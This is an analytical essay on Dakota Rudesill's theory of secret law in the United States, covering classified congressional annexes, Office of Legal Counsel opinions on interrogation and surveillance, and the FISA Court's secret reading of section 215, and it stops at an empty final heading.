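# Dakota Rudesill's "Coming to Terms with Secret Law" and Its Theory of Legal Secrecy

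## What Rudesill means by secret law, and why he separates it from secret facts

The United States publishes most of its law. Statutes appear in the United States Code, agency regulations in the Federal Register, and court rulings in printed and online reports. Secret law consists of rules that bind officials, and sometimes determine what happens to private people, but that the public may not read. Examples include Justice Department memoranda on interrogation, court rulings on surveillance, and classified documents that intelligence and defense statutes refer to.

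The phrase "secret law" is older than the campaign against terrorism that made it familiar. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, said he coined it in 1964 for rules that federal agencies applied but did not publish. Complaints about such rules helped produce the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets the public demand executive branch records. The Supreme Court later found in the act "a strong congressional aversion to secret (agency) law", as quoted in Elizabeth Goitein's 2016 report for the Brennan Center, *The New Era of Secret Law*. But FOIA exempts classified information and does not apply to Congress.

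*Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) examines the charge that the government was again making secret law and concludes that all three branches were doing so. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State, had worked in all three, including a period in the intelligence community. His 150-page article appeared in volume 7 of the *Harvard National Security Journal*, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). The leaks exposed rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), which Congress created in 1978 to rule on national security surveillance in closed proceedings. The court had secretly interpreted a public statute to allow bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Critics also objected that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions generally bind the executive branch,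 had left its opinions on interrogation and targeted killing unpublished.

Rudesill complained that participants in the debate over secret law had examined only pieces of the subject. He repeated the complaint in *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*, a two-part summary for the national security law website Just Security. The complaint is fair about the depth of earlier work but slightly understates its range. In April 2008 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on secret law in general. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy, told it that such law was "inherently antithetical to democracy" (Aftergood 2008, *Statement of Steven Aftergood*). He also gave the senators a catalog of its many current forms, as the Federation of American Scientists (2008) reported at the time. Congress's own part in secret law had received far less attention. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*,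 a later study of the executive branch, calls Rudesill's account of classified legislation the most authoritative there is.

### The definition and its edges

Rudesill defines secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance" but are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. He intends the term as a neutral description. He denies suggesting "anything nefarious" and expresses respect for the officials who draft these documents, in a passage reproduced on the Election Law Blog.

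Rudesill's definition covers any legal authority that binds someone and that the public cannot read. Binding presidential directives and court orders qualify, as do unpublished agency regulations and the classified annexes that congressional committees write to accompany bills. So do handbooks that an agency's staff must follow, and OLC opinions, because the executive branch treats them as precedent. A memorandum that a general counsel may ignore does not qualify, however sensitive its contents, because it binds no one. An unclassified opinion can still be secret law if the Justice Department never releases it.

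Most of the difficulty lies in the first test. To show how thin the line between law and policy can be, the Brennan Center uses the example of surveillance guidelines that are full of "shall" and "will" but give nobody a right to sue and carry no penalty for a breach. Courts ask whether a document appears binding on its face or whether the agency applies it as binding, which comes close to saying that a rule has the force of law if it appears to. Rudesill's definition has the same circularity. In practice, much depends on how officials treat a document, which outsiders can seldom observe.

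The second test is also hard to apply in some cases. Jonathan Hafetz, another law professor, replied to Rudesill in Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* that drone strikes, a standard example of secret law, fit the label badly. Officials had explained the legal basis for the strikes in speeches from 2010 onward: a global armed conflict with al Qaeda, a 2001 statute authorizing force, self-defense against imminent threats, and the international law of armed conflict. But the public had no way to learn what "imminent" or "civilian" meant in an actual case. Hafetz concludes that the law was public but too general to constrain anyone, and that courts could give it content by reviewing particular strikes after the fact. His point means that the public would still lack some of this knowledge even if every legal authority were published, though it does not show that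 the definition is wrong. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, makes a related philosophical distinction between law that is merely obscure and law that is secret.

### Two attempts to define the problem away

Rudesill responds to the suggestions that secret law is a contradiction in terms and that it is only a grand name for ordinary confidentiality. If either were true, there would be no distinct problem of secret law to address.

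The first came from the 2008 hearing, where Bradford Berenson, a former associate counsel to President George W. Bush, told the senators that "true" secret law did not exist in the United States (*Testimony of Bradford A. Berenson*, 2008). He took law to mean rules for future private conduct, with sanctions for people who break them. He agreed that secret rules of that sort would be intolerable, but said that no part of the government could lawfully make them. He argued that OLC opinions, FISA Court orders and classified executive orders govern the executive branch's internal workings, and that the officials they bind can read them, so no one risks punishment under a rule they could not have known. Berenson added that Congress could review most of this material, and that legal documents were entitled to as much protection as other sensitive information.

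Rudesill defines law by whether an authority requires compliance, regardless of who must comply. The reason, given in the Just Security summary, is that people have an interest in determining the rules their government operates by as well as the rules they themselves live by. This is the better view of law, since most of the Constitution binds only the government and nobody considers it any less law for that reason. Federal courts take the same approach to agency rules, asking whether an action binds private parties "or the agency itself". Berenson departs from his own definition when he calls the classified intelligence budget "secret law" in the most literal sense, because a budget doesn't regulate any private person's conduct.

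Berenson's factual premises are also weaker than they sound. The officials concerned cannot always read the rules. The Brennan Center recounts that the Justice Department refused to show the NSA's own general counsel its legal justification for the agency's warrantless surveillance. Rules addressed to officials can also affect the public. Manes points to the No-Fly List, whose basic criteria for adding and removing names the government withheld from the public. Those criteria instructed government employees, but they affected whether private travelers could board a plane. Manes therefore makes "external effects" the first of five scales for judging any secret law. (The others are how novel and unforeseeable the rule is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy lasts and how deep it goes.) Berenson is still right on a narrow but important point. Punishing people under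 a rule they could not read would be worse than any of this, and critics of secret law should not write as if the two were the same.

The other attempt compares secret law with documents that courts and lawyers keep secret every day, such as sealed search warrants and confidential settlements. These documents bind people and the public cannot read them, yet few people object.

But these documents apply public law to particular people. Anyone can look up the Fourth Amendment, the statutes and the precedents under which a judge grants a warrant, and the contract law under which a court would enforce a settlement. Manes contrasts a sealed warrant, which troubles no one, with a sealed body of law about searches, which would be intolerable. Rudesill finds both kinds of secrecy in the history of the FISA Court. The court at first issued short classified warrants against particular targets, much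 like sealed criminal warrants. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, its judges began writing long opinions that interpreted statutes and the Constitution for whole programs, in effect creating a classified common law.

The reply works, but Rudesill's definition needs another criterion to support it. A sealed warrant requires compliance and the court withholds it, so it is secret law under his wording. To exclude it, he needs to add the criterion of generality. The Brennan Center states this criterion openly, saying that law sets standards for future conduct across a class of cases, even if the class turns out to be very small. Adding it may also exclude things Rudesill wants to include, such as a classified line that caps spending on one program for one year, which is more like a sealed order than a code.

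### Why a republic should tolerate less secrecy about law than about facts

In his central argument, Rudesill responds to Berenson's claim that legal materials are nothing special. He concludes that a republic can tolerate more secrecy about facts than about law. He uses "secret facts" to mean classified information about programs, methods or events, such as an informant's identity or a satellite's capability.

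Rudesill separates secret law from secret facts because a law obliges or empowers people, and a piece of information does neither. His example of a fact is what Vladimir Putin had for breakfast. Even if an intelligence service keeps it secret, no one has to do anything because of it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a rule from a gunman's order on similar grounds in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that people can use a rule as a standard to guide what they do and to criticize those who depart from it. People cannot use a rule in either way if they cannot discover it. Lon Fuller went further in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where promulgation is one of eight conditions that a ruler must meet to make law at all. One of the ways Fuller's imaginary King Rex fails is by writing a code and keeping it a state secret.

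A law also has to be consistent with other law. Two classified reports on the same missile may disagree, and analysts can tolerate the disagreement until they learn more. But if a public statute forbids an interrogation method and a secret opinion permits it, the interrogator has two incompatible instructions, and everyone who knows only the statute is mistaken about the law. Rudesill writes that under George W. Bush, OLC secretly reconstructed the law on interrogation, surveillance and detainees to get around well-known limits in statutes, the Constitution and international law.

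Finally, every state needs secret facts, but a state could conceivably do without secret law. Diplomacy, military plans and intelligence sources all depend on secret facts. Rudesill calls secret law a practical response to the dilemma of applying legal rules to activities that officials believe they must hide, and a country can choose whether to adopt such a response.

Goitein's report for the Brennan Center reaches the same conclusion for somewhat different reasons. Law lasts longer than most government actions and covers more situations, so concealing one rule conceals the basis of many decisions. Law also expresses what a society stands for. The philosopher Christopher Kutz develops this point, arguing that citizens know what kind of political community they belong to partly through its laws, and that keeping those laws secret estranges them from it. An individual secret operation, even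 a shameful one, does less of that damage.

Rudesill draws support mainly from three provisions of the Constitution. The Journal Clause requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings, "excepting such Parts as may in their Judgment require Secrecy". The Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations "made by Law". The Statement and Account Clause, in the same sentence, requires the government to publish a regular account of its receipts and spending. These provisions fit his distinction between secret law and secret facts reasonably well, because the one express permission for secrecy covers a record of what legislators did, which is a kind of fact, and no clause grants a similar permission for statutes.

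But this is inferred from what the Constitution doesn't say, and no clause expressly requires Congress to publish its statutes either. The accounts need to appear only "from time to time", which leaves room for delay. Berenson cites the Journal Clause for the opposite purpose, as proof that the founders accepted legislative secrecy, and adds that Congress has long passed the intelligence budget without publishing more than a total. The provisions show a preference for open law but fall well short of banning secret law.

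Three of the broader constitutional values weigh against secrecy, and two can favor it. Self-government suffers because voters can neither consent to a hidden rule nor ask for a different one. Individual liberty suffers because people cannot contest a power they do not know the government has claimed. The separation of powers suffers when one branch writes rules that the other two never see. On the other side, the common defense may fail if an adversary learns the rules of an operation, and effective government needs room for frank deliberation. Rudesill grants both points in Just Security and allows that officials and their lawyers must be able to think through sensitive decisions in private. The separation of powers can also support secrecy. Berenson invokes it to defend executive privilege, arguing that a president needs confidential advice to do the job the Constitution assigns.

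### Who has to know the law

The first two steps of the argument prove less than they seem to. A rule can guide only people who know it, but only NSA analysts need to know a rule that governs NSA analysts. Consistency requires someone with access to both the public and the secret rules to reconcile them, and a lawyer with a security clearance can do that. Hart's own theory suggests the same. He held that in a developed legal system, officials must accept the system's basic rules as common standards, while ordinary citizens need only obey. He thought a society in which only officials accepted those rules might be deplorable, but he did not deny that it would have law. Berenson could therefore accept both steps without changing his testimony.

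Fuller supplies part of what is missing. One of his reasons for promulgation was that people outside the government cannot check whether officials follow rules those people cannot read. That reason applies fully to rules that bind only officials, perhaps more strongly than to the criminal code. The rest comes from a premise about democracy, which Rudesill states when he describes law as embodying the people's sovereign right to make their own rules. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because without it the argument would show only that the executive branch should share its secret law with more officials, not that it should disclose that law to the public.

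The third step, necessity, also has a weak point. A country can do without secret law only if its lawyers can state the rules without revealing the facts. Berenson doubts that they can, because an opinion on whether a covert operation is legal has to describe the operation. The Brennan Center answers that lawyers mix the two from habit and could draft for publication if they had to, as the FISA Court's more recent opinions show. That answer is convincing for interpretations of statutes, but less so for a rule that would be easier to evade if people knew it, such as the threshold at which a surveillance system flags a transaction.

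Because of cases like that one, Rudesill does not ask for everything to be published. He leaves room for some secret law through the publicity principle, the idea, associated with Immanuel Kant, that a law is legitimate only if it could withstand being made public. Kant's test, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is a thought experiment in which an official asks whether a plan would survive if everyone affected knew of it, so a rule can pass without ever being announced. But some defensible rules would fail because announcing them defeats their purpose. Rudesill mentions the date on which price controls take effect, since sellers who knew it in advance would raise their prices first. To address this problem, the legal philosopher David Luban suggests that the public can debate and approve a policy of keeping certain kinds of rules secret, even though it cannot debate the rules themselves.

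Such approval makes sense only if people know that there is something to approve, which is why the distinction between shallow and deep secrets matters here. The public knows that a shallow secret exists but not what it contains, while even the existence of a deep secret is hidden. When a public statute refers to a classified annex, a reader learns that a rule exists and roughly what it concerns, and can write to a senator about it. Nobody outside the government can do the same about an unannounced presidential directive, because they don't know it exists. Rudesill regards deep secrecy as the worst kind and as a danger peculiar to the executive branch, which can both write a rule for itself and carry it out with its own personnel. He argues that Congress and the FISA Court make secret law mainly to control the executive, so they have to share it with at least one other branch.

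The distinction between deep and shallow secrets is useful but less sharp than it sounds. David Pozen, the legal scholar who developed it, treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of a secret, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. By that measure, the FISA Court's phone-records rulings were fairly deep secrets. Some members of Congress knew of them, and the public knew that the court issued classified orders, but ordinary readers of the statute had no hint that its meaning had changed. Rudesill's claim that the court cannot make deeply secret law rests in part on a duty of public notice that Congress imposed only in 2015.

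Shallow secrecy allows only a limited form of consent. A voter who knows that an annex exists can object to annexes in general, or trust the committee that wrote this one. Only people with clearances, including those who wrote the rule inside, can try to judge whether it would survive publication.

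## How Congress gives classified annexes the force of law

Congress has passed wholly secret statutes only between 1811 and 1813. On January 15, 1811, in closed session, it adopted a resolution warning that the United States would not watch calmly while Spanish Florida passed to another foreign power. An act of the same day authorized President James Madison to take possession of East Florida if the local authorities agreed or if it was necessary to prevent a foreign occupation. It let him use the army and navy and gave him $100,000. In March, Congress passed a third measure delaying publication of the first two. A fourth, in February 1813, authorized Madison to occupy the disputed land around Mobile, west of the Perdido River. The government published all four in 1818.

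These four measures met every formal requirement for making law, since both houses passed them and the president signed them. They were deep secrets because there was no public sign that they existed. The secrecy ended within about seven years, once the diplomatic reason for it had passed, but officials stayed cautious about the subject for much longer. David Hunter Miller's *Secret statutes of the United States* (1918), a State Department memorandum, is marked "Confidential. For official use only", although the statutes had been public for a hundred years by then.

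Congress now passes a public statute and puts part of the law in a classified document that the statute mentions. Neither house votes directly on that document, so the Florida measures are a precedent for hiding a legal text from the public, but not for making law this way.

### From committee letters to annexes

For most of the twentieth century, Congress funded secret activities through vaguely worded public statutes. The appropriations committees then sent agencies sealed letters explaining which classified programs the money was for, as Rudesill (2016) recounts in *Classified Legislation*, a summary of his findings for the website Lawfare. The letters had no legal force, so the arrangement worked only if the committees could trust agencies to follow them.

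Two congressional inquiries in 1975 and 1976, one led by Senator Frank Church and the other by Representative Otis Pike, damaged that trust. Together they documented assassination plots by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the illegal opening of mail, and spying on Americans by the FBI and the NSA. Many observers concluded that informal oversight had failed. Both houses set up permanent intelligence committees, and Congress began to regulate intelligence agencies through yearly legislation.

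Congress controls agencies mainly by deciding what they may spend, but a public statute listing the budget of each secret program would expose the programs. Classified annexes solved this problem by letting a committee write detailed instructions in a classified document and use one sentence of the public act to make some or all of them binding. Rudesill sees no obvious alternative that would let Congress use its spending power over the most sensitive activities, and he observes that the annexes do not leak.

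His defense is persuasive when annexes are compared with the letters. An agency that exceeds a limit in an incorporated annex breaks the law, rather than just offending a committee as it did when it disregarded a letter. This history supports Rudesill's view that Congress makes secret law mainly to control the executive branch.

### How one yearly act works

Three annual acts have classified annexes: the Intelligence Authorization Act, the National Defense Authorization Act and the Department of Defense Appropriations Act. The two authorization acts set policy and spending limits, and the appropriations act provides money.

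Committee staff draft a public bill, a public report explaining it and a classified annex. The annex usually contains tables of money and personnel, which the intelligence committees call the Schedule of Authorizations, and prose in which the committee explains the figures and tells agencies what it wants done. Other members of the chamber may read the annex in a secure room, though Rudesill reports that few do. The House and Senate then vote on the public bill, which refers to the annex. The president signs the bill and distributes the relevant parts of the annex to the agencies, which are supposed to comply.

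The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2015, which President Obama signed in December 2014, shows how much a statute can depend on its reference to a classified document. Section 101 authorized money for a list of intelligence agencies but gave no amounts. Under section 102, the amounts and the limits on personnel "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations". Without the Schedule, the provision has no figures and sets no limits. In a public statement quoted in *ODNI*, a post in the government secrecy newsletter Secrecy News, the committees wrote that the Schedule "has the legal status of public law".

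Other provisions confirm that Congress meant the figures to bind. Section 103 of the same act let the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, exceed the personnel limits by a small margin after notifying the committees. That permission would be unnecessary if the limits were only advisory. Section 504 of the National Security Act, a permanent statute, also bars agencies from spending money on an intelligence activity unless Congress has specifically authorized it. An official may therefore have to check a classified table to learn whether a payment is lawful.

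Starting in 1991, defense acts went much further and incorporated their entire classified annexes. The authorization acts did so through 2002, and the appropriations acts through 1995. The usual clause in the authorization acts made the annex part of the act and required any spending on a program in the annex to follow the annex's terms, conditions and restrictions. This gave legal force to the committees' prose as well as their tables. For example, an instruction in an annex that the Air Force test an aircraft before buying more of them was legally binding.

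Congress has also referred to classified annexes in statutes to cover single programs. At the height of the Iraq war, it set aside $4.8 billion for "classified programs" that only an annex described. In 2003, after a public outcry, it ended Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The act that ended the project also authorized a replacement for counterterrorism and foreign intelligence, "described in the Classified Annex". The act's public text allowed agencies to use the replacement only for operations abroad or for foreign intelligence work against people who were not citizens. But people who had campaigned against Total Information Awareness could not find out what its replacement did.

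### What Rudesill counted

To measure the practice, Rudesill searched the public record of the three annual acts from the 95th Congress, which began in 1977, through the 113th, which ended in January 2015. He looked for provisions that could be "reasonably read" to give a classified annex legal force, and for committee reports accompanied by a classified annex.

| What he counted | Result |
|---|---|
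| All public laws in the period | 10,082 |
| Laws with at least one such provision | 68 |
| Provisions giving an annex legal force | 124 |
| Provisions incorporating a whole schedule or annex, or a large part of one | 61 |
| Committee reports with classified annexes | at least 271 |

The 68 laws are about 0.7 percent of the 10,082 passed, but that figure understates how common the practice is, because most of those laws had nothing to do with secret programs. Many only named a post office or made some other minor change. If Congress had passed all three yearly acts every year, it would have passed about 114 of them in the period, and 68 is roughly 60 percent of that.

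Two of the article's figures need correcting. In the text, Rudesill gives a rate of more than three laws a year, but 68 laws over his 36 years is about 1.9 a year. He seems to have confused laws with provisions, since the 124 provisions average 3.4 a year. The period also covers 19 Congresses, or 38 years, not 18 Congresses. The totals are unaffected, and using 38 years lowers the averages only slightly.

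Rudesill's most striking finding is that Congress passed 35 of the provisions in 2011–14, more than in all of 1977–92, although it was passing fewer laws overall. The Brennan Center also reports a sharp rise. But the number of provisions is a poor measure of the amount of secret law. A single sentence in a 1990s defense act could turn an entire annex into law and count only once, while four narrow references in a later act, each giving force to a single budget figure, would count four times. The count could therefore rise while the amount of binding secret text fell. The rise shows that Congress refers to its annexes more often, but it doesn't establish that Congress is making more secret law.

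The count of 271 reports needs similar care, because a single act can generate several. House and Senate committees may each write an annex to their own version of a bill, and negotiators then write another for the final version. Many of the reports were therefore drafts of a later text or alternatives to it. Rudesill found 45 reports from the final stage that mentioned incorporation.

When Rudesill wrote, the government had never published a classified annex, even with passages blacked out. Outsiders could not tell whether an annex ran to two pages or two hundred, how many of its sentences were commands, how many of those commands affected private people, or whether agencies obeyed them. Rudesill uses public references to the annexes to reject the common belief that they are "just a pile of budget numbers", since committees repeatedly mention detailed directions inside. The Brennan Center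 also found evidence that incorporated provisions include substantive rules as well as funding and staffing figures. These clues show that annexes contain rules of some kind, but give little idea of how many there are or how important they are.

### Whether an annex can be law

The Constitution requires both houses to pass the same text (bicameralism) and to send it to the president for signature or veto (presentment). The Supreme Court enforced both requirements strictly in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when it stopped a single house of Congress from overriding an executive decision. An annex on its own meets neither requirement, because committee members and their staff write it and the president, as Rudesill puts it, "signs bills, not reports or addenda".

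Congress gives classified annexes the force of law through incorporation by reference. Both houses pass a bill containing a sentence that refers to the annex, and the president signs it. Congress openly uses the same technique to give maps and technical standards legal force, and in 1999 it enacted several entire bills by citing their numbers. The technique seems sound as long as the document is final when members vote. If a committee could alter the annex later, a few members would be changing the law by themselves, which *Chadha* forbids.

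The public can look up a map that a statute refers to, but not a classified annex. When members vote for a long public bill without reading it, reporters, lobbyists and constituents can read it for them and raise an alarm. Outsiders cannot do this with an annex, or confirm that the document in the safe is the one Congress meant. This is a serious democratic weakness but a weaker constitutional objection, because the formal rules for making law do not mention publication.

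How much of an annex counts as law also depends on how a judge reads statutes. Textualists enforce the enacted words and distrust committee reports, because neither house votes on them. They could accept the Schedule of Authorizations, because the enacted text refers to it, but would give little weight to the prose around it. Purposivists ask what Congress was trying to achieve and treat committee reports as evidence of that, so even an annex that no statute incorporates could affect how they read a public provision. Purposivism is harder to defend here than elsewhere, since a judge would be interpreting public law using a document the public cannot read. The Brennan Center similarly warns that the intelligence committees' closed hearings and drafting sessions can leave people inside and outside government with different understandings of the same statute.

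The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews bills on the president's behalf, complained about incorporation in both the Bush and Obama administrations. The complaints suggest that incorporation has real effects, because an administration has little reason to oppose a provision it can ignore. But they are not neutral evidence on whether the practice is proper, because officials can negotiate over an instruction in a committee report and lose that freedom when the instruction becomes law.

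Robert Litt, then the general counsel for the Director of National Intelligence, made a more precise objection in 2015, after Secrecy News described the annexes to the intelligence acts as legally binding secret law. Litt wrote in a letter that only the Schedule "has the force of law". He said the rest of the annex expresses the committees' views, which agencies would ordinarily follow "as a matter of comity", meaning out of respect for another branch. Secrecy News accepted the correction, as did an unnamed congressional intelligence committee staff member, who nevertheless called the remaining text "binding in practical terms" and said that the executive branch does follow it.

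Rudesill cites Litt as agreeing with him about the Schedule but considers Litt's distinction too narrow to describe the whole practice. It does not cover the defense acts that incorporated entire annexes, or the provisions that require a particular program to follow conditions in an annex. Rudesill is right about those acts and provisions, but Litt has the better legal argument about the recent intelligence acts. The Supreme Court took the same view of ordinary spending bills in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), holding that instructions in a committee report do not legally bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the statute. An agency that ignores such instructions does not break the law, though it risks a smaller budget the next year.

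Litt's distinction complicates Rudesill's theory. In a modern intelligence annex, the part that Congress clearly enacts is the Schedule, a table of yearly spending limits that hardly resembles a general rule. The part that sets rules for agencies' conduct looks more like law, but Congress has not enacted it. Only the defense annexes of 1991–2002 and the references to single programs clearly combine legal force with rules of conduct, so they are better evidence for Rudesill's theory than the Schedule, the example he and others cite most often.

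### The provisions in the 2026 act

The U.S. Congress continued this practice in its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes the year's intelligence act as one of its divisions. Like section 102 in 2015, section 6102 authorizes the amounts listed in the classified Schedule. It no longer refers to personnel limits, however, so the Schedule has a narrower legal role than it had a decade earlier.

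Some of the budget figures are public. The act gives the Intelligence Community Management Account, which pays for the Director of National Intelligence's coordinating work, $678,853,000 plus any further amounts the Schedule specifies. For the whole National Intelligence Program, the government had disclosed only its request for $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee wrote that it could not disclose the details of its budget recommendations because of the classified nature of intelligence work.

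Congress also forbids the president to publish any part of the Schedule, except the overall budget total and what must be disclosed to carry out the budget or comply with other law. The ban has no end date. A president who wanted to publish a spending limit would therefore need Congress's permission, although critics of secret law usually blame executive officials for classifying too much.

Another clause, section 6301, limits the effect of the secret figures in the Schedule. Authorizing money for an intelligence activity does not make the activity lawful if the Constitution or other law has not already authorized it.

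In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the committees write that the Schedule "has the status of law", as they did in 2015. The final annex, which they call "the Agreement", also overrides the classified directions in the earlier House and Senate annexes on the programs it funds, much as a later statute overrides an earlier one. The committees' language about unenacted directions is stronger than Litt's word "comity" would suggest. They write that the executive branch "shall comply with" all direction in the two committees' reports. But this wording does not defeat Litt's argument, because the act gives the explanatory statement only the standing of a conference committee's explanation, which is not a statute.

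The defense side of the act has its own division of public funding tables. In recent defense authorization acts, the section that opens those tables applies common rules to the authorized amounts and to any accompanying classified annex. This follows the narrower pattern that Rudesill found in later defense acts, in which Congress gives legal force to budget levels but no longer incorporates the entire document. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the following year's bill, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, again describes the Schedule as incorporated by reference.

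Agencies do not always carry out duties that have the force of law. In the 2026 explanatory statement, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and its House counterpart complained that officials had not set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, which the public text of the previous year's act required, and gave them 30 days to comply. Because that duty was public, anyone could learn of the failure and ask about it. If an agency ignored a duty in the annex, the committees could respond with a classified complaint or a budget cut, and the public might never learn that the duty existed.

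## Classified legal opinions in the executive branch and the FISA Court

Rudesill finds classified legal opinions in two places, the Office of Legal Counsel and the FISA Court. These opinions can change how officials apply a statute without changing its text, so a reader of the statute has no sign of the change. A classified annex, by contrast, has legal force only because a public statute refers to it.

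### How OLC's advice becomes binding

When the White House or an agency asks OLC whether it may lawfully do something, OLC's lawyers interpret the relevant statute. The executive branch treats their answer as settled unless a court, the president, the attorney general or OLC itself later overturns it. According to the Brennan Center, the head of OLC told a conference in 2015 that most of the office's advice is given orally or by email and is still binding "by custom and practice". OLC seldom reverses itself. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked at OLC, found in 2010 that the office had later modified or withdrawn fewer than 6 percent of its interpretations.

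An OLC opinion also protects the people who rely on it. Michael Mukasey, attorney general under George W. Bush, said the Justice Department could not prosecute someone for acting on one. Jack Goldsmith, who led OLC in 2003 and 2004, thought such a prosecution "practically impossible" even if the opinion was wrong. The department that would bring the charges has already called the conduct legal, though OLC cannot pardon anyone. CIA officers called parts of one interrogation opinion a "Golden Shield". An opinion can therefore narrow a criminal statute while it is in force, a change that would normally take an act of Congress.

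In FOIA lawsuits, the Justice Department has described these opinions as mere advice. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this in 2014, ruling that an opinion written for the FBI was not the FBI's "working law" (the rules an agency actually applies) unless the FBI adopted it. The Brennan Center replies that the court conflated OLC's final decision about what the law means with the agency's later decision about what to do. This reply is convincing when OLC forbids something. But when OLC permits something, the agency remains free not to do it, so a permissive opinion fits awkwardly with Rudesill's requirement that secret law "require compliance". Such an opinion mostly binds other officials, especially prosecutors, who have to accept that the conduct is lawful.

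Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, argues that deliberation becomes secret law when officials settle on an interpretation and it begins to guide conduct. By that test, an OLC opinion is deliberation while in draft and becomes law once it is final.

### Interrogation and surveillance after 2001

A federal statute makes it a crime for officials abroad to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on prisoners. In August 2002, OLC advised the White House that physical pain counted as severe only if it matched the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death. Its lawyers took this threshold from statutes on health benefits, which use similar words to define a medical emergency. They also concluded that the ban could not bind the president as commander in chief. Congress had not changed the statute, but it no longer prevented waterboarding in the CIA's secret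 prisons.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required a court order to intercept communications between foreign targets and people in the United States. In November 2001, John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the act left the president free to order such surveillance without a court order because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. But Congress had called the procedures in federal law the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance, and had allowed only 15 days of it without a court order after a declaration of war. The inspectors general of five agencies reported in 2009 that Yoo had not addressed the 15-day provision.

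Yoo's argument relied on the canon of constitutional avoidance. When a statute has two plausible meanings and one might be unconstitutional, courts use this canon to choose the other, on the assumption that Congress did not mean to test the limits of its power. Morrison objected to the executive branch using the canon in secret. Congress can read a court's public ruling and pass a clearer statute, but if OLC applies the canon in a classified opinion, Congress doesn't know there is anything to correct. The canon also lets the president's lawyers resolve doubts about the president's own powers in the president's favor while appearing only to interpret a statute.

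Goldsmith, a conservative who shared many of the administration's aims, found the interrogation opinions so badly reasoned that he withdrew two. He wrote that administration lawyers had got around FISA with "flimsy legal opinions that they guarded closely so no one could question" them. The White House had told OLC not to show the interrogation opinions to the State Department, which would have objected, and Yoo's own supervisors did not know of the surveillance program. When other Justice Department officials learned of Yoo's reasoning, their objections nearly led the department's leaders to resign together.

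This history is strong evidence that secrecy protects weak reasoning, but publishing an opinion does not always solve the problem. In December 2004, OLC published a new opinion on torture that abandoned the organ-failure standard. In a footnote, it said that none of its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would change. Five months later, OLC secretly advised the CIA that it could keep using waterboarding and other harsh methods, alone or in combination. Readers of the public opinion would have known the legal standard but had little idea what it allowed.

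Presidents also make binding rules directly. National security directives have the same legal force as executive orders, but most are secret when issued. The four administrations from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama published only 44 of their 276 directives when they issued them, according to the Brennan Center. Presidents can also secretly depart from published executive orders, according to an OLC opinion that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse persuaded the George W. Bush administration to partly declassify in 2007. OLC concluded that a president who departs from an order has not violated it but has "modified or waived it", and need not tell anyone. The published order can then mislead readers because it remains on the books.

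### The secret reading of section 215

The FISA Court began making general rules in 2004, when the Bush administration started asking it to approve surveillance programs that had been running on the president's authority alone. That year the court allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata in bulk, meaning records of who communicated with whom and when, without the content. The court accepted that a huge body of records could be relevant to terrorism investigations because records of terrorists' communications were somewhere in it. Government lawyers used this ruling as precedent in 2006, when they asked for telephone records under a different law.

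That law was section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. It let the government obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. The government argued that analysts could not tell in advance which calls would reveal a connection, so they needed records of all calls. In May 2006 the court agreed and ordered telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of the numbers their customers called and the time and length of each call.

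By August 2013, 14 judges had approved the program 34 times, but none had written an opinion explaining how the phone records of most of the country met section 215's relevance test. The first such opinion came that month, after the program had become public. The usual account of the court, that it replaced short warrants with long opinions, therefore fits the internet program better than the court's most famous decision.

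The court enforced its own rules to some extent. In 2009 the government reported that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the standard the court had set. Judge Reggie Walton found that the agency had broken the privacy rules so often that an essential part of them had "never functioned effectively". But the court had approved the program for almost three years before it learned of the problem, and only because the government reported it.

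A few legislators knew that the secret law had diverged from the public one. Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate in 2011 that it was almost as if there were "two Patriot Acts", and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. Classification rules barred him from explaining the difference.

Snowden's leak enabled the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to challenge the program in court. In February 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed a lawsuit against another surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. That June, the *Guardian* published a leaked order requiring part of Verizon to hand over its customers' records. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the NSA had collected its records.

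In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the Second Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges reasoned that records must be relevant to a particular investigation. The government's reading would exclude nothing, they found, because any record might one day be useful in fighting terrorism, and it would also allow the bulk collection of financial and medical records. They called this view of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" and did not decide whether the program was constitutional.

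The secret court heard only the government's side, which probably contributed to its error, but a trial judge in New York heard both sides and also upheld the program. The Second Circuit later reversed him. It is clearer that secrecy delayed any serious test of the government's argument for seven years.

### Whether telling Congress was enough

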